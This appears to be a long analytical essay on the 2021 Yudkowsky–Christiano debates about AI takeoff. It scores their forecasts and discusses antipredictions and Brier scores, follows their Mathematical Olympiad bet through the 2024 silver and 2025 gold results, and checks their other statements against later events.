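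When a forecaster declines to predict, a crowd's public forecast can partly substitute for the missing prediction. In the later September log, Yudkowsky said he would give Christiano credit for beating superforecasters on questions about AI, even questions on which Yudkowsky had no view of his own, because it would show that Christiano's style of thinking worked at all. He wondered about letting Christiano or Shulman choose the investments in his $6,000 retirement account, so that he would notice if their reasoning made money. Comparing Christiano with the crowd would show whether he forecasts well, but not whether he forecasts better than Yudkowsky, unless Yudkowsky adopted the crowd's figures or gave his own.

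The remaining defence for declining to predict was the time it would take. Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed in September that Yudkowsky didn't need to spend his time learning to beat superforecasters. In the November comments, Christiano added that betting might not be a good use of anyone's time, and that if so, he had been wrong to claim the high ground.

A forecaster can reasonably decide that becoming an expert on benchmarks would take too much time, but that doesn't excuse them from giving a rough number. Yudkowsky suggested that he and Christiano compare their intuitions before doing any research, and Christiano agreed that this would take less effort. A ten-second guess might be poor, but Yudkowsky claimed that other people's considered forecasts were worse than his sense of how the world works. The most direct test of that claim is to compare his rough guesses with their forecasts.

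By late September, Yudkowsky had named developments that would make the world look more like the one Christiano expected, such as ordinary good programmers earning $20 million a year. He said this put the two of them in an uneven position, and that Christiano should now describe events that would make him worry. Christiano named several.

Yudkowsky also said it was a shame Christiano's view couldn't be falsified yet, because so much of it depended on AI companies making a lot of money, which they weren't doing in 2021. Yudkowsky thought the world might end before they did. His complaint is fair, because although Christiano was much more willing to forecast the next few years, his central claim about takeoff was no closer to being tested than Yudkowsky's.

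### What five events could show

Christiano's model of a fair contest was a batch of five events, to each of which he gave a 5% chance and Yudkowsky 20%. If the events are independent, the possible results look like this:

| Events that happen | Probability at 5% each | Probability at 20% each | Result favours | Trust in the 20% forecaster, starting from half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 33% | 5%, by 2.4 to 1 | 30% |
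| 1 | 20% | 41% | 20%, by 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 2 | 2% | 20% | 20%, by 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 3 or more | 0.1% | 6% | 20%, by 50 to 1 | 98% |

One batch wouldn't settle much, because even if 20% is the right figure, there is a one in three chance that none of the events happens and Christiano scores better. Four batches with no events would favour him by about 31 to 1, which would be hard to attribute to luck.

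Christiano also considered eight events, each with a 4% chance by his estimate and a 12% chance by Yudkowsky's. He calculated in the comments that he would gain by a factor of 2 if none of them happened. If exactly one did, Yudkowsky would gain by a factor of about 1.6, slightly more than the 1.5 Christiano estimated.

If one forecaster gives a surprise a 5% chance and another gives it 20%, it takes about eight unsurprising results to offset the evidence from one surprise. People remember AlphaGo and forget the benchmarks that improved gradually that year, so a score kept from memory will favour whoever expected more surprises.

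Yudkowsky did count results on both sides, as he had with the October graph and EfficientZero. But neither man had said beforehand how much such results should count, so anyone weighing them had to decide how far to change their view.

### "That would not surprise me"

Yudkowsky often makes what he calls antipredictions, which contradict someone else's confident forecast without offering another confident one. If people say the final phase of AI definitely can't begin in 2022, he says it wouldn't surprise him if it did. He knows this sounds bold, but he means it as an admission of ignorance, and he thinks they are claiming knowledge they don't have.

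There is a good case for declining to predict. In his November comments with Christiano, Yudkowsky described sceptics who say that some achievement won't happen in the next five, ten or twenty years. They are usually right for a while, because most years aren't the year it arrives, but they keep saying so until about two years before it happens.

If an achievement arrives at the end of the twentieth year, someone who says at the start of every year that it won't happen within five years will be right fifteen times and wrong five times. That is a respectable score, but all five mistakes come when a warning would have been most useful. Someone who gave a 25% chance every year would have been right on average without falsely reassuring anyone, but they wouldn't have known when it was coming either.

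In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky recalled asking a panel of prominent AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI couldn't do within two years. After a silence, two of them offered tentative answers. The question is useful because it makes people say where their confidence ends. If they can't name anything, they have little basis for sounding sure about what AI won't do in the next twenty years.

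An antiprediction is hard to score when it has no number. "That would not surprise me" could mean 10% or 50%. Suppose somebody else gives the event 5%. If it happens and we read the remark as 50%, the speaker wins by 10 to 1. If it doesn't happen and we read the remark as 10%, the speaker loses only slightly. Choosing the reading afterward credits the speaker with a 50% chance that the event happens and a 90% chance that it doesn't, which adds up to 140%.

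The extra 40% makes a large difference over time. Suppose someone says that none of twenty events would be surprising, an opponent gives each of them 5%, and exactly one happens, just as the opponent expected. The scores depend on how we read the remark:

| Reading of "would not surprise me" | Result |
|---|---|
| 10% for every event | The opponent wins by 1.4 to 1 |
| 50% for every event | The opponent wins by about 20,000 to 1 |
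| 50% for the event that happened, 10% for the rest | The opponent loses by 3.6 to 1 |

A speaker can get undeserved credit for foresight without anyone being dishonest, because listeners remember the remark that came true and forget the nineteen others. Giving a probability with each remark prevents this, even if it is only "somewhere around 10%".

On 21 September, when Christiano and Yudkowsky were looking for late signs of takeoff, Yudkowsky proposed a partial test of his own views. He could list things that he thought AI probably wouldn't manage before the end. He expected AI to manage some of them, because people would seize on whichever tasks he had wrongly thought were hard. But if AI managed more than half, he said, it would be a bad sign for him. This is a clear standard that he set for himself, and applying it required only the list.

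### Whether he refused to bet

MIRI closed the series of conversations in February 2022 with an open discussion. Christiano wrote there that he usually answers questions by giving probabilities over a broad range of futures, instead of "bailing" by saying the future is hard to predict. He thought Yudkowsky was overselling his own way of thinking, and said this had drawn him into the argument. But he attributed more of the difference between them to how they communicate. Another participant thought Christiano was willing to "go specific" where Yudkowsky wasn't, and understood Yudkowsky to be saying he had no special knowledge of the next few years.

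Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, was harsher. In a later forum thread, he complained that people hardly ever bet on the danger from AI. He had tried and failed to arrange a bet with Soares, and he thought Christiano's attempt with Yudkowsky had produced little beyond a bet on the Mathematical Olympiad, which seemed to him almost unrelated to the danger.

Bensinger replied that this wasn't an honest summary. He said Yudkowsky had never claimed to know the year-by-year path of AI, only where it leads, whereas Christiano did claim to know the path. Bensinger therefore thought the natural bet was for Christiano to list many specific predictions and for Yudkowsky to bet against the list as a whole. He said Yudkowsky had repeatedly proposed this with little success, and had spent many hours looking for other bets.

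Turner thought this proved his point, because on Bensinger's account Yudkowsky's view made no checkable near-term predictions beyond the obvious ones. Turner contrasted this with a theory of his own, which he had abandoned on the spot because of an experiment, until he realised he had read the data backwards. He also objected that the proposed bet would have Christiano take all the risk while Yudkowsky judged him by a private standard. Turner would have preferred formal rules and a Brier score for each of them. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities someone gave and what happened, counting an event as 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. Turner wouldn't give credit for trying to find a bet, because then people could earn it by appearing to try.

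The logs don't fully support either Turner or Bensinger. Yudkowsky didn't refuse to bet, since he proposed the basket of trends and later gave odds on the Olympiad that differed from Christiano's. But Bensinger leaves out that Christiano was willing to bet on the basket once someone could say how to count the breaks, and that Yudkowsky then said he might not take such a bet. Turner is right that betting against a list still requires a number. If Christiano expects 90% of his predictions to come true, Yudkowsky has to say whether he expects 80% or 50% before a bet can be scored.

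Turner's theory is also a useful comparison because it was about networks he could train that week, so he could test it and drop it quickly. Yudkowsky's theory is about systems that nobody has built. It would be unfair to expect as many experimental tests of it, but it is reasonable to believe it less firmly until there have been some.

### The longer record

A forecaster who says little about the next few years can still point to his past forecasts. Yudkowsky did this in the November comments to the log by Yudkowsky and Christiano, saying that he had done better than Hanson and that his early judgment of general AI's importance had held up better than those of most people in his circle at the time. He had also written, in his commentary on Christiano's essay, that GPT-3's generality refuted Hanson's belief that AI would remain a collection of specialised tools.

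In June 2022, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, published a less flattering review, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He was writing for people who adopt Yudkowsky's estimates of the danger on trust. He argued that Yudkowsky's record of dramatic forecasts was mixed at best, and that they should defer to him less. His clearest examples were these:

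| When | What Yudkowsky expected |
|---|---|
| Up to 1999 | Nanotechnology would arrive suddenly by 2010 and by default kill everyone |
| 2001 | His own small institute would build an AI that surpassed people, probably around 2008 or 2010 |
| 2008 | A small project could make a sudden leap to overwhelming AI without needing much computing power |

Defenders replied that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first two forecasts and had since written at length about the mistakes in his early thinking. They also said that a list of errors leaves out his successes, above all that he took the danger of AI seriously long before most researchers did.

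These are good replies to the claim that Yudkowsky is a bad forecaster in general. A list of hand-picked errors can't give a success rate, and people should get credit for correcting themselves. But the 2008 forecast is harder to set aside. He was nearly 30, it was part of the debate he says he won, and the leading AI systems have since come from companies that spend billions on computing power. Someone who counts only Hanson's error about generality will conclude that Yudkowsky won easily, but Yudkowsky was also wrong about who would build the systems and what they would need.

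The early errors may also help explain his later reluctance to predict. He put dates on both of the forecasts he made around the age of 20, and both dates passed uneventfully. He later insisted that timing is nearly impossible to predict. He seems to have sincerely learned this from his errors, which makes his reluctance in 2021 easier to respect. It also means that he has few successful dated forecasts to point to when he asks for trust.

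He has sometimes said in advance what might happen. On 27 January 2016, the day DeepMind announced that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, he wrote on Facebook that a neural network playing Go far above the trend was a warning sign he had already named in private conversation. Readers can't check a private prediction, so it shouldn't count for much. But in the same post he suggested that the next sign might be a jump in the ability of machines to write programs, to a level still below that of humans but beyond what AI had seemed able to do. Codex fits this description fairly well. He deserves a little credit for saying this publicly more than five years before Codex came out, though he would deserve more if he had given a date or a probability instead of saying only that it might happen.

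### When silence is fair

A forecaster can reasonably decline to predict if he has nothing to add to the crowd's forecast. The simplest way is to say so and adopt that forecast as his own. Yudkowsky came close to this when he said that anyone could get his forecast for a benchmark by asking a superforecaster. A forecaster who adopts the crowd's forecast shares its successes and failures, and he can't later claim that a result surprised the crowd but not him.

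A forecaster may also decline because the answer would take weeks of research or be dangerous to publish. If it's dangerous, he can write the prediction down, publish a digital fingerprint of the text, and reveal the text once it is safe. Readers can't learn the contents from the fingerprint, but they can use it later to confirm that he hasn't changed a word. He would have to publish the fingerprint under his own name and eventually reveal every prediction he made this way, since otherwise he could make ten contradictory ones and reveal only the one that came true. Yudkowsky could have done this with his ideas about the missing design.

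A forecaster can decline to predict the path to an outcome when his claim about the outcome has its own support, as the claim that ice melts does. Nobody has tested a theory of takeoff that well, so a forecaster who makes no predictions about the years before it is asking people to judge his argument alone, and they may reasonably find it strong or weak. He isn't entitled to the extra trust that correct predictions would justify.

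A forecaster who declines to predict is being evasive if he still claims that recent events favour his view. That claim implies that his view gave those events a higher probability than its rivals did, so he should be able to say roughly what probability it gives to the next such events. The same applies if he says that other people's methods keep failing. He is also being evasive if he calls the future unpredictable whenever somebody asks for a number but rules out a four-year doubling of the economy with great confidence, unless he can explain why that question is easier.

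By these standards, Yudkowsky could reasonably say that he didn't know which trend would break, and could withhold a design he thought dangerous. But he should have said how often he expected trends to break before using the word "flatfooted". A rough percentage would have been enough, and he could have given one without knowing which benchmark would jump or when. Christiano couldn't claim credit for being unsurprised by GPT-3, but he had offered to put numbers on almost anything that came next.

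## The Mathematical Olympiad bet, from odds to result

Yudkowsky gave a rough percentage for one event. In November 2021, in the comments on his and Christiano's first log, he put at least a 16% chance on AI being able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Christiano settled on 8%, and they bet credibility rather than money.

The Olympiad is a yearly contest for school students. They attempt three problems in each of two sessions of four and a half hours, and each problem is worth seven points. About 8% of contestants win gold, according to *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025).

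### From 1% to 8%

Yudkowsky suspected that theorem-proving programs could improve a lot if people put more effort into them. He thought progress might depend on a key idea, as it had in Go, where researchers combined neural networks with tree search. Somebody might already have published the idea theorem proving needed, he thought. He wouldn't have been surprised by shocking headlines about theorem proving in 2023 and an Olympiad gold in 2024.

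Christiano would have been very surprised to see an AI win gold by the end of 2025. He put the chance of that at under 4%, and the chance of gold by 2024 at about 1%, then 2%. He agreed that theorem proving had attracted little money, so spending could grow enormously and there were probably easy improvements to find, but he didn't expect these to be enough for gold.

Yudkowsky's own figure came from another thread. A reader had mentioned that Metaculus forecasters gave AI about an 8% chance of meeting the IMO Grand Challenge by 2025, with a median date of 2039. To meet the challenge, an AI must win gold, and its makers must release it publicly before the contest. Yudkowsky set aside the release condition and doubled the 8% to 16%. He said he would have to look into the subject before deciding how much higher to go.

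Christiano, who had been at the Olympiad in 2008, went through the papers from 2011 to 2020 and imagined how a very impressive theorem prover would do. Gold looked unlikely in four of those years, tough but possible in another four, and within reach in 2011 and 2015. He had forgotten how often four complete solutions out of six were enough for gold, as they were in 2011, 2012, 2015 and 2017. An AI could also try again every year until there was an easy paper. He wrote that he was "feeling bad about my 4%" and raised his estimate to 8%. He kept the 4% for the harder feat of solving the most difficult problem on the paper.

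Another reader suggested that a better bet would lower the bar until Yudkowsky thought success more likely than not. Yudkowsky replied that it would be very hard to find anything in the next five years that he thought 75% likely and Christiano thought 25% likely. Bensinger explained this as a flatter set of expectations, in which someone can give a 16% chance to enormous progress in theorem proving without giving more than 50% to moderate progress.

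### The terms

In February 2022, OpenAI announced a program that had solved two Olympiad problems. Christiano, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, took the occasion to restate the forecasts:

| Event at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025 | Christiano | Yudkowsky |
|---|---|---|
| An AI that existed before the contest can win gold under its time limits | Under 8% | Over 16% |
| Such an AI can solve the hardest problem | Under 4% | No figure |
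| AI reaches bronze or silver | Perhaps 20% | No figure |

People could argue about which problem is hardest, so Christiano chose a rule in advance. Problem 6 counts as the hardest unless it is geometry, or it is algebra and problem 3 is combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and arranging things). In those cases, problem 3 counts as the hardest. He thought machines could solve most geometry problems and many standard kinds of algebra problem without much ingenuity.

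Christiano also said that a gold would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a fast takeoff, which he called "hard", from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky would earn one bit of credit, which is a factor of two. If AI won gold only in some years and never solved the hardest problems, Christiano's estimates would move in the same direction but by less, and a silver would not change them.

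Yudkowsky announced no such figures. In November he had said that hearing Christiano's 1% had probably moved his considered view somewhat towards it, but that they should compare their independent estimates. Christiano now asked him to name a higher number if he wanted more than one bit of credit. Otherwise Yudkowsky could gain from a vague "at least" if AI won, but lose nothing for it if AI didn't. Christiano emailed Yudkowsky about this, and then treated the forecast as exactly 16%.

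Yudkowsky stressed in his reply that they had reached this bet only after he named several events that looked more likely on Christiano's view than on his, such as somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model. Christiano offered a matching bet on growth, giving more than a 25% chance to four consecutive years of over 10% growth before 2045. As with the earlier growth bet, Yudkowsky could hardly win this one until the world was about to end.

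### Before the contest or by the end of the year

Yudkowsky and Christiano had described slightly different events. Yudkowsky spoke of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". An AI might show that capability on old Olympiad problems that its makers had kept out of its training. Christiano required an AI that existed before the contest it entered. A system finished in November 2025 could therefore win the bet for Yudkowsky under his own wording but not under Christiano's.

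Manifold's prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* would pay out if either man acknowledged that an AI had won gold. Early in 2025, its traders argued about whether a new model could settle the bet by doing well on the 2024 problems. Christiano told them he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

In a longer statement before that contest, he gave 10% as the probability he would have put on a looser version, in which AI could attempt the 2025 paper until the end of the year. He would have gone much higher if any old paper counted. He also set out how he would judge an attempt:

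- The AI could write in ordinary or formal language, but had to submit a single proof for each problem.
- Partly correct answers earned nothing.
- A company could grade its own system if its conclusion looked defensible.
- It couldn't make a hundred full attempts and report the best one.

These rules came more than three years after the bet, but before anybody knew the result. The market stood at 45% at the time, so the outcome was still quite uncertain.

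### Silver in 2024, gold in 2025

Google DeepMind and OpenAI reported these results:

| | Google DeepMind, 2024 | OpenAI, 2025 | Google DeepMind, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Points | 28 | 35 | 35 |
| Points needed for gold | 29 | 35 | 35 |
| Problems given in | Formal language | Ordinary language | Ordinary language |
| Time | Minutes for one problem, up to three days for others | Two sessions of 4.5 hours | Within the 4.5-hour limit |
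| Graders | Two Olympiad gold medallists | Three former medallists | The Olympiad's coordinators |

The 2024 attempt combined two systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), people translated the problems into a language in which a computer can check proofs. The mathematicians Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers scored the answers. The systems earned 28 points, one short of gold, but under Christiano's rule against partial credit they were a whole problem short, and they had taken far too long. Still, 28 points would have earned gold in any of the four years in which Christiano had found four solutions to be enough.

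OpenAI announced its gold on 19 July 2025, three days after the second exam. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes an OpenAI researcher saying that the model had no tools or internet access and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. OpenAI arranged the grading itself and required its three graders to agree on every score. Scientific American's *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?* reports that a three-person team started the project a few months before the contest.

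Google DeepMind announced its result two days later. Luong and Lockhart report that Olympiad coordinators marked its answers by the criteria they used for students and found all five solutions complete and correct. The coordinators didn't check the system or how the company had run it. The company had given its model a collection of good solutions to other problems and some general hints on Olympiad problems. Christiano's rules didn't forbid this.

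Google DeepMind's grading was the stronger evidence, but either result was enough to settle the bet. Both systems attempted the paper within a week of the exams, so the difference between the two men's wordings of the bet no longer mattered. Christiano confirmed that AI had won gold, and the market resolved to yes.

### The hardest problem

Christiano's separate forecast about the hardest problem turned out better for him. His rule picks these problems:

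| Year | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | Hardest under the rule | Did AI solve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Combinatorics | Algebra | 3 | No |
| 2025 | Number theory | Combinatorics | 6 | No |

The 2024 result depends partly on the rule for choosing the hardest problem. AlphaProof solved problem 6, which was the hardest on the exam for people, since only five contestants solved it. Christiano had said he would rather choose the hardest problem after seeing the exam, and that approach might have led to problem 6. But AI also had to meet the contest's time limits, and Google DeepMind had reported finishing only one problem within minutes and taking up to three days on the others. AlphaProof would probably have missed the time limit even if problem 6 had been chosen.

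There was no such doubt in 2025. Neither company's model solved problem 6, although AI has since proved research results far harder than any Olympiad problem.

Christiano gets little credit for this forecast, because he had no opponent. Even if Yudkowsky had given the event a 10% chance, the fact that it didn't happen would have favoured Christiano by only 96 to 90. The forecast does show that he had a good sense of which problems would be hard for AI. He expected it to have most trouble with unusual combinatorics problems, and these were exactly the ones AlphaProof missed in 2024 and both models missed a year later.

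### An unusually lopsided paper

Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the 2025 golds revealed little about what AI could newly do. Evan Chen, who coaches the US team, rates the difficulty of Olympiad problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". The five problems that both models solved were rated 5, 15, 15, 20 and 25, and the one they missed was rated 50. Only one other IMO exam since 2000 had five problems rated 25 or below.

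AI had already solved harder problems than those five. AlphaProof had solved one rated 40 for difficulty in 2024, and Google had reported in May 2025 that its Deep Think model had solved one rated 30 from the US national Olympiad. A model already on sale before the contest could solve the new paper's problem rated 25 when researchers gave it four tries. Epoch AI therefore saw the gold mainly as progress in reliability, since each model had one submission per problem and made no logical slips in five of them. Epoch AI had set out its standard before the contest, when its *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* separated results that would be informative from results that would only create excitement.

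The argument is convincing about the summer of 2025, when the gold was a small step from a few months earlier. But the bet was made in 2021, when Christiano doubted that four years of work would be enough. The gold was a large step from that point, and most of the surprising progress came before the exam.

Their bet also covered the chance of an easy paper. Christiano had raised his forecast partly because AI would get several chances at one. In a 2022 comment, a former jury member of another mathematics contest noted that an AI might score 35 points on the 2015 paper without being anywhere near able to solve the final problem, which was in combinatorics. In 2025, the models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 35 on that year's paper without solving its final combinatorics problem. But an easy paper also raises the score needed for gold. The models had to solve all five of the easier problems,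 whereas in 2015 they could have missed one and still won gold.

### What a factor of two is worth

Yudkowsky gave an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano did, so the likelihood ratio is 2. Someone who had given the two forecasters equal weight, and judged them only by this bet, should now give Yudkowsky a weight of 67%. If no AI had won gold, the likelihood ratio would have been 92 to 84 in Christiano's favour, and his weight would have risen to only 52%.

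Even this may be too large a change. A commenter in 2022 thought a factor of 1.05 was more reasonable, because neither man had spent much time on the question. Christiano agreed that readers needn't follow his arithmetic. The bet compared a few hours of his thinking with a few hours of Yudkowsky's, but people wanted to know whose model of AI was right.

The gold medal would have favored Yudkowsky's forecast more strongly, by over 4 to 1, if Christiano had kept his earlier figure of under 4% instead of raising it after reading past Olympiad papers. Christiano later said that this revision wasn't really about forecasting AI, since he made it within a week and without seeing any progress in AI. He thought he had overestimated how hard his own subject was. He also pointed out that Yudkowsky had picked the forecast he most disagreed with, which tends to turn up an opponent's mistakes.

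In a side forecast, Christiano gave an AI that won gold only a 20% chance of solving all six problems, and he guessed that Yudkowsky would say about 50%. The models solved five. If the guess was right, this result favours Christiano by 80 to 50, which would reduce Yudkowsky's overall lead from a factor of 2 to a factor of 1.25. But Yudkowsky never gave a figure, so nobody can fairly score him on this forecast.

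Neither man expected the gold, but Yudkowsky was less wrong. His Brier score on this question is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, while someone who always says 50% would have scored 0.25. This doesn't make either of them a bad forecaster, because events with a 16% chance should happen about one time in six.

A single bet at these odds was unlikely to settle much. If 16% was the right probability, it would take nearly ninety independent bets like this one for the evidence to favour Yudkowsky by 20 to 1 on average. In most of them the event wouldn't happen, which would slightly favour Christiano.

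Christiano planned to change his view of takeoff by slightly more than the credit he promised Yudkowsky. Raising his probability of a fast takeoff from 30% to 50% means treating an AI gold as 2.3 times as likely under a fast takeoff as under a gradual one. Combined with his overall 8% probability of gold, this implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance if takeoff would be fast and 6% if it would be gradual. Under his own terms, he should change his view by less than he planned, because AI won gold in only one of the four years and didn't solve the hardest problem.

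### What the bet tested

Christiano said in advance that the bet tested "a particular intuition" about a field he had never worked in. Nobody had invested much in theorem proving, so there was hardly any trend to extrapolate, and his belief in smooth progress where many people are competing didn't apply. He also thought AI might win gold well before it had a massive effect on the economy. A gold in 2025 is therefore compatible with a gradual takeoff and didn't show that trend extrapolation had failed.

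The bet didn't test Yudkowsky's idea of a core of generality either. He got 16% by doubling a crowd's forecast, which he thought was too low because the field was neglected and one idea might lead to a breakthrough. He and Christiano even favoured similar methods for theorem proving. The result supports his broader belief that other people are too sure of what AI won't do soon. The basket of trends was meant to test that belief, and the Olympiad is one item from such a basket.

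Yudkowsky's description of how it might happen was more accurate than one would expect from the number alone. He had asked what in Christiano's model ruled out a shocking headline about theorem proving followed by another a year later. The silver and the golds came about a year apart, though each came a year later than in his scenario. His guess about a missing idea was also partly right, because AlphaProof combined a language model with the learning method of AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo.

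But the systems that won gold looked more like what Christiano expects of AI in general. They were versions of the large language models that companies were already spending heavily on, and weaker systems had come close first. He had worried most that an improved version of the 2021 theorem provers would win in an easy year. Even so, progress in mathematics was faster than he had expected. Before the 2025 contest, he put it near the 90th percentile of his expectations.

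After the golds, a forum commenter argued that METR's time horizons had made the results predictable. OpenAI's o3 could do 20-minute tasks with 80% reliability. The commenter added six months for the delay between building a model and releasing it, assumed that horizons in mathematics double every three months, and got a horizon of 160 minutes by July. Contestants have an average of 90 minutes per problem. With a doubling time of four months the answer falls to about 95 minutes, and without the six-month allowance it falls below 40. Another commenter was wary of the word "predictable", since the calculation came after the result. Nobody could have done the calculation in 2021, because METR hadn't yet begun to measure time horizons.

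## Checking the other 2021 statements against events

The Olympiad was the only event that Christiano and Yudkowsky bet on. They made many other statements in 2021 that can now be checked, but they seldom gave probabilities, so most verdicts are rough. The verdict "Both can claim it" marks statements too vague or too widely shared to separate the two views.

| Forecaster | Statement in 2021 | Later events | View favoured |
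|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | Nvidia's markup will erode, and its shares will lag other AI companies | Gross margin rose from 62% to 71%, and shares rose more than eightfold by the end of 2025 | Neither, but Christiano was wrong |
| Christiano | Coding assistants will start below $10 million a year and then double yearly | They started near $50 million, and one product passed $2.5 billion in early 2026 | Yudkowsky, slightly |
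| Christiano | Investment in AI will climb steeply | Alphabet's capital spending rose from $25 billion in 2021 to $91 billion in 2025 | Christiano |
| Christiano | Theorem proving will stay below human level until November 2026 | AI now solves famous open problems | Yudkowsky |
| Christiano | Automated research will stay below human level until November 2026 | AI speeds up research but still shows poor judgment | Christiano, slightly |
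| Christiano | There is a one in three chance that AI proves the Riemann hypothesis before steady 7% world growth | The proof came in November 2026, with growth near 3% | Yudkowsky, slightly |
| Both | GPT-3 needs only scaling and modest changes (Christiano) or a major new design (Yudkowsky) | Transformers remain in use, with a new way of training them to reason | Both can claim it |
| Yudkowsky | Spending above $50 billion on one project looks somewhat like Christiano's world, and $10 trillion strongly so | Plans have passed the first figure but not the second | Christiano, weakly |
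| Yudkowsky | AI will pass through the human range faster with each new task | Mathematics took less time than Go | Both can claim it |
| Yudkowsky | Regulation will keep AI from lifting world output much | World output grew by about 3.3% in 2025 | Both can claim it |

### Nvidia

Christiano thought in 2021 that Nvidia was selling its chips at about ten times their cost, and that competitors such as Google would soon close the gap. Nvidia's accounts give gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, only for the whole company. It rose from 62% in the year to January 2021 to 71% in the year to January 2026, while revenue grew thirteenfold. This means the company went from charging about 2.7 times its production costs to charging about 3.5 times.

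For the bet on shares, Christiano was happy to compare Nvidia with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips. Yudkowsky asked what period he had in mind for the fall in the markup, but they never settled on one, and the result depends heavily on it. Over the next twelve months, Nvidia's shares fell by about 40% and TSMC's by about a third, so Christiano would have won a one-year bet. By the end of 2025, Nvidia's shares had risen to more than eight times their price on the night of the conversation, and TSMC's to about two and a half times.

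Christiano made this mistake by trusting a causal argument over a trend. Nvidia's shares had outperformed his other semiconductor shares the year before, and he expected competition to reverse that. Extrapolating Nvidia's lead would have produced a better forecast. Yudkowsky made no forecast, but he did remark that such a large markup seemed out of place in the competitive world Christiano described, and the markup has lasted.

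### Income from coding

GitHub Copilot, the first widely sold product built on Codex, went on sale in June 2022 for $10 a month. Microsoft, which owns GitHub, told investors that more than 400,000 people had subscribed in the first month. If they all paid, they would bring in about $48 million a year, nearly five times Christiano's upper limit for the starting point.

Doubling every year from $48 million would have given about $570 million by February 2026. By then, Anthropic was reporting annualized revenue of more than $2.5 billion from Claude Code alone. Revenue from AI coding tools had therefore grown at least threefold a year on average, even without counting Copilot or other competitors.

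If Yudkowsky and Christiano had bet over or under Christiano's figures, whoever took "over" would have won easily. Yudkowsky might not have taken that side, because he had allowed for anything from stagnation to a massive leap. He deserves some credit for including the leap, but not much, because his range was so wide.

It is harder to judge whether the growth was gradual or sudden. Claude Code's growth looks like a jump, since it went on general sale in May 2025 and was earning $1 billion a year by November, although Copilot and others had already been building the market for three years. Weaker assistants had also come first, as Christiano expected.

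Christiano also argued that if an AI able to end the world could appear suddenly, products earning $100 billion a year should sometimes appear suddenly too. Yudkowsky expected regulation to prevent such products. But few rules limit the sale of coding tools, and no coding tool had suddenly reached that revenue by early 2026. This is mild evidence for Christiano's view, since regulation can't explain the absence of such a tool.

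Christiano also claimed in the November comments that almost all AI profits would come from areas that had been almost as profitable in recent years. This looks wrong if measured by revenue, since chatbots and coding assistants earned next to nothing in 2021, but better if measured by profit. Through 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were losing money while Nvidia, which already had a profitable business selling chips to data centres, earned tens of billions of dollars a year. Christiano didn't say how broad an "area" was, so both men could claim to have been right.

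### Investment

Christiano's forecast that investment would climb steeply has held up well. Alphabet, which owns Google, spent about $25 billion on buildings and equipment in 2021 and $91 billion in 2025. In February 2026 it told investors to expect $175 billion to $185 billion for the year. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta together planned to spend about half a trillion dollars in 2026, mostly on data centres and chips for AI.

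The two views differed on how large AI would become. In the September log by Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said he was forecasting that AI would rise "to absurd levels quite fast", while Yudkowsky's model was consistent with AI staying small. Yudkowsky said he would start to be surprised, though not extremely so, if a project to build general AI ever attracted more investment than a TSMC factory, which costs roughly $20 billion.

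Whether anyone has passed Yudkowsky's $50 billion mark depends on what counts as a project. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centres over four years. Suppose that spending of $50 billion favours neither view, that $10 trillion favours Christiano by Yudkowsky's ratio of 20 to 1, and that this ratio grows by the same factor each time spending doubles. A $500 billion project would then favour Christiano by about 3.7 to 1. This overstates the evidence, because Stargate's partners had announced the money but not yet spent it, and because the data centres serve paying customers as well as training new models.

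Christiano suggested a clearer threshold in the same conversation, when he asked what it would mean if Google spent $100 billion training a single model. He said this was only slightly more than he expected somebody to spend eventually. No company has announced a training run costing close to that much.

### World growth and regulation

The International Monetary Fund estimated in January 2026 that world output had grown by 3.3% in 2025 and would grow by about the same in 2026. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% until the end, and it has been lower. Christiano's view didn't require fast growth by any particular year, so an ordinary year is only slight evidence against it.

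Low growth also doesn't show that regulators are holding AI back, because AI's effect on output would be small at this stage even without regulation. Three companies planned to spend a combined half a trillion dollars in 2026, which is about 0.4% of the world's annual output of about $117 trillion, so even doubling that spending would barely change the total.

Yudkowsky underestimated how quickly people would adopt AI. On the first night he said that if the world lasted until 2035, he could perhaps see neural networks becoming as common as computers were in 1995 or 2005. About a billion people used the internet in 2005, and OpenAI reported 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in October 2025, ten years before his date. Self-driving cars have also done better than his example, which needed a newly built, fenced-off city. By 2025, Waymo was selling driverless rides on ordinary streets in several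 American cities.

### Beyond GPT-3

Christiano expected that larger models, perhaps with a change to what training rewards, would be enough for AI to seem to understand what was going on. He did not think AI was missing a core of generality. Yudkowsky thought this would take a bigger change than the jump from GPT-1 to GPT-3, and he expected GPT-6 or something similar to have at least one major design difference.

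GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was far more capable than GPT-3. OpenAI's technical report gives few details of its design, but describes it as a transformer trained to predict the next piece of text. This favours Christiano, because no publicly known change to the design was big enough to explain the improvement.

The next large improvement is more ambiguous. In September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, a model trained to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%. The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own reasoning model, R1, in January 2025. R1 is still a transformer, and DeepSeek taught it to reason by rewarding correct answers.

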